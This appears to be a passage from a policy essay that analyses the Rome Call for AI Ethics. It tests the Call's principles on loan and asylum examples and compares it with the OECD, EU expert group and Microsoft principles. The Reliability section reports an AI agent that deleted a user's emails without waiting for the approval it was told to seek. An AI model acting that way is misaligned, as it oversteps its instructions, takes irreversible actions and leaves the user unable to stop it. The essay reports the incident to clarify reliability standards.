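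Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper on scores that predict reoffending. If two groups have different underlying rates, an imperfect model cannot equalise all the error rates while keeping its positive predictions equally accurate in both groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar conclusion in 2016 for scores that express a probability.

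The bank could remove the difference only by creating another. It could relax the test for Group A until it wrongly refused 5% of good payers there. If 80% of its refusals were still right, it would then catch only 100 of the 500 defaulters, and the other 400 would take on debts they couldn't repay. Or it could wrongly refuse 20% of good payers in Group B as well. Another 120 good payers would then be refused loans, and no one in Group A would gain.

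Group A may default more often because lenders have long charged its members higher interest. In that case, the model's predictions could be accurate and still "follow" a bias, to use the short version's word. The Rome Call doesn't specify which of these meanings applies, so a bank could satisfy one of them and truthfully announce that its model was unbiased.

### Responsibility

The responsibility principle is circular in the signed text because it requires people to proceed "with responsibility" without specifying what that involves. The rest repeats the transparency principle. The principle does at least name the people it applies to, those who design and deploy AI.

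The short version has more content, because it requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. It shifts attention from taking care beforehand to answering for the result afterwards, so "Accountability", the name on the RenAIssance Foundation's website, fits it better than "Responsibility".

Suppose the model refused the woman because its data included a debt she had already paid. She complains to the bank, which replies that it bought a reputable product and that an officer made the final decision. The officer replies that bank policy forbids approving anyone above a certain risk score, and that the screen shows no reasons. The developer replies that its contract describes the score as advice, and that lending decisions are the bank's business.

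Each answer is partly true, and under the signed text all three could argue that they had proceeded responsibly. Under the short version, something has clearly gone wrong, but the wording does not specify who must put it right, or whether taking responsibility means apologising, correcting the record or paying compensation. The bank could even comply by naming the loan officer, who had the least power to prevent the mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone".

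EU law deals with part of the problem by giving each company its own duties. Under the 2023 ruling on credit scores, a scoring company cannot argue that only the bank made a decision, and Article 86 requires the bank to explain how it used the system. The Rome Call could have done something similar in a sentence or two, for example by making the organisation that uses a system answerable to the people affected and letting it recover the cost from the developer.

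Under the heading of accountability, the Addendum instead discusses misinformation. It calls for standards to certify where digital content comes from and a reliable method for tracing its history. These would help the bank detect a forged payslip but would not help the woman with the repaid debt, because knowing where content came from does not make anyone answer for a decision. A later sentence does ask developers, suppliers and users of generative AI to be responsible in its use, but this repeats the circularity of the signed text.

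### Reliability

None of the three versions gives a measure or threshold for reliability. The signed text requires only that systems "be able to" work reliably, so a system that does so only some of the time could satisfy it. Kahn noted in 2020 that researchers disagreed about the right standard for measuring an algorithm's robustness.

A testable version would have to specify a task, a population, a measure, a limit and a consequence. For example, it could require the bank to stop using the model if, in any twelve months, the number of approved borrowers who default differs from the model's prediction by more than 10% in any region or age group. The 10% limit is arbitrary, but anyone could check whether the model stayed within it.

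Even this version would leave out the mistake that matters most to the woman, which is refusing an applicant who would have repaid. The bank only learns whether the people it approved repay their loans. To find out about the people it refused, it would have to lend to some applicants whom the model advised it to refuse. This makes figures like those in the table above hard to collect.

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as make predictions, raise a further problem. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described asking an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval before doing anything. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on Yue's real inbox the agent began deleting messages. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. According to Yue, the larger inbox had forced the software to condense its record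 of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait.

"Work reliably" could mean finishing the task or staying within the instructions, and in the first sense Yue's agent was doing rather well at clearing an inbox. A bank might have an agent prepare loan files but leave every refusal to an officer. If the agent sent the refusals itself and all were correct, the signed text would not make clear whether it had worked reliably. Yue's case also shows why a test of reliability should specify the population of cases it covers, since good results on a small inbox did not carry over to a large one.

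### Security and privacy

The sixth principle protects the privacy of "users". The user of a lending model is the bank, but the private information in it belongs to the applicants, so the principle, read literally, doesn't protect them. The signatories surely didn't intend this. The GDPR avoids the problem by protecting anyone whose personal data an organisation processes.

"Securely" is just as open to interpretation. The bank might need to guard against hackers who steal its records, applicants who forge documents, or employees who look up their neighbours, and each threat requires different precautions. The Rights section calls for "robust digital security measures" without naming any, and the Addendum adds only that the systems have "great power".

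Privacy can also conflict with impartiality. To find out whether its model refuses more good payers in one ethnic group than in another, the bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which is among the most sensitive data it could hold. The European Union's 2026 amendments address this conflict. They treat detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, and they allow more developers and users of AI to process sensitive data for that purpose, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. The Rome Call lists privacy and impartiality without ranking them, so a bank could cite privacy as its reason for never collecting the data or checking for bias.

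## How the Rome Call compares with the OECD and EU guidelines

By the time of the signing in Rome, two international bodies had already published guidelines for AI that covered most of the same ground.

Governments adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles are for governments and everyone who develops or runs AI, and they cover inclusive growth and sustainable development; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Five further recommendations are for governments alone, on matters such as research funding and retraining.

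The High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts appointed by the European Commission, wrote the EU guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group presented them on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines start with four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means openness about how a system works and what it is for. The group derived seven requirements from these principles, then used the requirements to produce a list of questions that developers can ask about their own systems.

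Neither the Rome Call nor the OECD recommendation is legally binding, but the OECD expects countries that accept a recommendation to do their best to implement it. Italy's government, as an OECD member, had already made this political commitment nine months before its innovation minister signed the weaker promise in the Rome Call.

| | Rome Call (signed text) | OECD principles (2019) | EU expert group guidelines |
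|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Systems explainable "in principle"; a duty of explanation to consider | Information that lets affected people understand an outcome | Explanations adapted to the person concerned |
| Fairness | No bias or discrimination; everyone's needs considered | Equality, diversity and social justice | No unfair bias; affected people involved throughout |
| Accountability | Designers and deployers act responsibly | Those who develop or run AI answer for it, according to their role | Mechanisms for responsibility, including audits |
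| Robustness | Systems "able to work reliably" | Systems work properly even under foreseeable misuse | Accurate and reproducible results, with a fallback plan |
| Privacy | Privacy of users | Privacy and data protection | Privacy, data quality and controlled access to data |
| Human oversight | Nothing | "Capacity for human determination" | The first of the seven requirements |
| Redress | Nothing | A way to challenge an outcome | Adequate and accessible redress |
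| Environment | Prominent in the prose, absent from the six principles | Part of the first principle | Part of the sixth requirement |
| Education | A whole section, from schools to old age | Skills for using and working with AI | Training and public awareness |
| Work | Barely covered | Labour rights, retraining and help for displaced workers | AI that supports people at work |

### Oversight and redress

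The two empty cells are the most serious difference. Suppose an immigration office uses a program to decide asylum claims. The program gives reasons for its decisions, has shown no bias in tests, works in every language the applicants speak, rarely makes mistakes and keeps its files secure. A minister takes responsibility for its decisions in parliament. The office could fairly claim to follow all six principles of the Rome Call even if no official read the applicants' files and those refused had no way to appeal.

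In January 2023, Francis gave asylum requests as an example of decisions that should not be left to algorithms. Pope Leo XIV (2026) went further in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, asking for effective, informed and responsible human control over decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He warned that people on lists of suspects or in border-control databases risk becoming mere pieces of data. Neither the signed text nor the Hiroshima Addendum contains such a rule, so the popes have been stricter than the declaration on this point.

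The OECD text would help the asylum seeker somewhat. It gives the capacity for human determination as an example of a safeguard. It also calls for plain information about the factors and logic behind a decision, so that anyone it harms can challenge it. Under the Rome Call's duty of explanation he might learn the same facts, but the document doesn't give him a way to use them to challenge the decision.

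The EU group distinguished three kinds of oversight. With a human "in the loop", an official could intervene in every asylum decision. With a human "on the loop", staff would monitor the program and step in when something looked wrong. With a human "in command", the office would control whether, when and how to use the program. The group did not insist on a human in the loop everywhere, though it wanted more testing and stricter governance where people had less control. An immigration office could therefore argue that it was in command, though the man's file might still go unread. Francis's remark, taken literally, would rule out leaving the file unread.

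Human review doesn't guarantee much either if the official has four minutes per file and a supervisor who counts disagreements with the program. Redress matters separately because it gives the man a second chance with somebody who isn't under the same pressure.

### Older people, schools and nature

The Rome Call is stronger than the OECD text on people who may never be good customers for AI. It provides for offline services for older people, which would help a retired woman who wants to renew her bus pass at a counter. The OECD principles have no such provision and concentrate on skills and jobs, so their recommendation on human capacity would help her less.

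The contrast with the EU guidelines is much smaller. The EU group asked for particular attention to children, disabled people and others at risk of exclusion, and for products that people can use whatever their age or abilities. It also counted unequal power, such as that between an employer and a worker, as a source of vulnerability. The Rome Call mentions "the most vulnerable" and "the weak and the underprivileged" without explaining who they are. The EU group at least listed possible causes of vulnerability, such as illness, poverty and lack of information. The EU text is more useful to a developer trying to make a website accessible.

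Unlike the OECD and EU guidelines, the Rome Call expresses the hope that schools will teach people to work for the community even when they get nothing from it. The OECD wants governments to equip people with the skills they need for AI, and the EU group mostly discusses training for those who make, use or are affected by it. But the Rome Call's broader view of education leaves it with almost nothing to offer a translator or an illustrator who is losing work to AI, while the OECD at least asks governments to help displaced workers through the transition.

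The Rome Call also treats nature, like people, as worth protecting for its own sake. It calls for AI to be developed "for the good of humanity and of the environment". In the OECD's first principle, protecting natural environments is one of several good outcomes listed, and the sentence ends with growth, well-being and sustainable development, which makes nature sound more like a means. The EU guidelines again come closer to the Rome Call. They say developers should take into account "the environment, including other living beings", as well as future generations. They also recommend examining how much energy a system uses in training, a subject on which the Rome Call gives less advice.

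### Dignity in the EU guidelines

The EU group's guidelines protect human dignity more firmly than the Rome Call does. The group accepted that developers will face conflicts between principles and must sometimes balance them. But it regarded certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so that no gain in efficiency or public safety could justify violating them.

The signed text has no rule of this kind, even though its whole argument starts from dignity. The EU group also explained dignity a little more fully, writing that people deserve respect as moral subjects and are not merely objects to be "sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". The word "conditioned" may be a clue to what "algorithmic conditioning" means in the Rome Call.

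However, the usefulness of an absolute rule depends on how clearly its terms are defined. The asylum program sorts and scores people, and its supporters and critics would disagree about whether it treats them *merely* as objects. The OECD text avoids this problem by listing dignity among a dozen or so values, with no special status.

### Microsoft's six principles

The document that most resembles the Rome Call's list is *The Future Computed*, a book on AI and society that Microsoft, one of the Call's signatories, published in January 2018, two years before the signing. The book has a foreword by Brad Smith and Harry Shum and sets out six principles.

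| Microsoft, 2018 | Rome Call, 2020 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Impartiality | The Rome Call adds human dignity as a reason |
| Reliability and safety | Reliability | The Rome Call drops safety |
| Privacy and security | Security and privacy | Hardly any |
| Inclusiveness | Inclusion | Microsoft stresses accessible design; the Rome Call stresses everyone's development |
| Transparency | Transparency | Microsoft wants systems people can understand; the Rome Call wants them explainable "in principle" |
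| Accountability | Responsibility | Microsoft wants designers and deployers to answer for how systems operate; the Rome Call wants them to proceed responsibly |

The lists match one to one. The Rome Call's later wording is even closer, since under the short version systems should be "understandable to all", and the campaign's website uses "Accountability" instead of "Responsibility".

The drafters had the opportunity to borrow from Microsoft. Smith met Francis at the Vatican in February 2019, when Microsoft and the Academy announced a joint prize for a doctoral dissertation on AI and human life. A year later, at the press conference before the signing, Paglia said that "those directly concerned" had invited the Academy to take up these issues, according to the Holy See Press Office. Industry therefore helped bring the subject to the Academy, but this doesn't establish who wrote the six principles.

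The resemblance may also have arisen without copying, because many AI ethics documents listed similar principles. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 such documents. They found five recurring principles, though none appeared in all 84: transparency (in 73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Anyone writing a short list of AI principles in 2020 would probably have produced one similar to the Rome Call's.

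Convergence explains the Rome Call's choice of topics well, but it explains less well how the document divides them. The OECD put fairness and privacy under one principle, and the EU group had seven requirements, two of which have no equivalent among the Rome Call's six principles. Microsoft's list has the same six divisions as the Rome Call, pairing privacy with security and separating inclusion from fairness. Both also lack a separate principle for human oversight, redress or the environment. These shared omissions are better evidence of borrowing than the shared principles, because there are many good reasons to include transparency and no obvious reason to leave out redress. Some influence from Microsoft therefore seems likely, but the resemblance can't prove it.

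IBM's principles, also from 2018, are less similar. They state that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and insights belong to their creator, and that AI systems must be transparent and explainable. The Rome Call's Introduction includes a version of the first idea, favoring technology that supports people over technology that replaces them, but it contains nothing about who owns data.

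The six principles committed Microsoft to little that it hadn't already promised. The requirements that would have been new to it were in the document's prose, and they were also unusual among AI ethics guidelines. In Jobin and her colleagues' survey of 84 such texts, sustainability appeared in only 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

### Vague and unenforced

Complaints about AI principles were already common in 2020. Kahn reported that campaigners had criticised earlier charters for not explicitly banning particular uses, such as autonomous weapons and algorithms in criminal justice. The Rome Call is open to the same criticism, because its ban on exploitation names no specific use and it does not mention weapons. Kahn also noted that neither IBM nor Microsoft had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud services, although Microsoft had recently won a large cloud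 contract from the Pentagon.

Brent Mittelstadt set out this complaint carefully in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), published shortly before the Rome Call. Many AI charters resembled the principles of medical ethics, which Mittelstadt argued work as well as they do because of the medical profession around them. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe duties to the patient. They have detailed norms developed over a long professional history, and tested ways of turning principles into decisions at the bedside. A doctor who ignores the principles can lose the right to practise. AI developers have none of these to the same degree, and they owe their duties mainly to their employers. The Academy works on bioethics, so it should have been familiar with this comparison.

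The EU guidelines drew similar criticism from within the expert group. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called them deliberately vague in April 2019. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, industry pressure turned the red lines into "critical concerns". The campaign group Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was also in the expert group, supported the guidelines' aims but stressed in *Laying down the law on AI* that the guidelines could only be a first step.

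The Rome Call's defenders can make the same reply, since its Introduction describes a search for shared language. A month after the signing, RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020) described the Church's modest hope of lending "meaning if not governance frameworks" to the use of AI.

A shared vocabulary already existed before the Rome Call, but Jobin and her colleagues found wide disagreement about what the common principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. The Rome Call used the same words without defining them, so it could do little to resolve that disagreement. Its contribution was the people it involved. Few AI charters had tried to bring together a software company and the leaders of several religions, and the language may have been new to those leaders.

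### What followed each text

The OECD text has changed the most. In November 2023 the member governments revised its definition of an AI system. The old definition covered systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. The new one adds "content", to cover generative AI, and allows for objectives that nobody has stated explicitly. The EU AI Act uses almost the same definition, so wording from a voluntary text now helps determine which companies have legal duties.

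A broader revision followed in May 2024. The OECD now asks for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. It also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", and added references to misinformation and environmental sustainability. The revision arguably weakened the 2019 text by adding the qualification "where feasible and useful" to the provision that developers should give people plain information about the logic behind an output.

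An OECD committee must report on how the organisation's principles are working. In its 2024 report, the committee concluded that countries were implementing them and that they remained fully relevant, though it was assessing principles that it is itself responsible for. The next report is due within five years of the revision. After that, the committee may wait up to ten years between reports, which is long given how quickly AI changes.

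The G7 also built on the OECD principles in 2023, when it wrote guidance for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems through its Hiroshima Process, which is separate from the Hiroshima Addendum. In 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' own reports on how they follow the related code of conduct, and Microsoft was among the first to submit one. The reports are voluntary, but outsiders can read and criticise them.

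The EU expert group tested its assessment list with companies and other organisations from June to December 2019, and published a final version in July 2020. One question is whether there is a way to stop the system safely. Nobody checks the answers, so a careless company can fill in the list without much thought. *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, later restated all seven of the guidelines' requirements as non-binding principles that should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. More importantly, the Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, although that duty will not apply before December 2027. It also bans some forms of social scoring, which was one of Metzinger's red lines.

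The Rome Call has mainly gained signatures. The July 2024 meeting in Hiroshima brought together eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants, according to the press release on the Religions for Peace Japan website. The Addendum that Benanti presented there covers misinformation, as the OECD's revision did two months earlier. It also calls for people to consider the long-term environmental impact of the technologies used, which the signed text never quite does. This request follows the six restated principles and is not part of them. The Addendum does not mention overriding or shutting down a system.

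Comparing the three is a little unfair, since the OECD has a permanent staff and the EU can pass laws, and the Pontifical Academy for Life has neither advantage. A better test of the Rome Call is whether it has changed what signatories do. The best evidence would be a company that changed or dropped a product and cited the Rome Call as the reason. IBM's and Microsoft's decisions on facial recognition in June 2020 looked promising, but neither company cited the declaration.

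Pope Leo seems to see the same problem. On 30 October 2026 he told AI researchers at a meeting organised by the Academy that many ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. He called this perhaps the most urgent challenge. He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and clear lines of responsibility, so that people can examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain a remedy for harm. The man whom the asylum program refused would need all of these, but a signatory could give him none of them and still be promoting the six principles.
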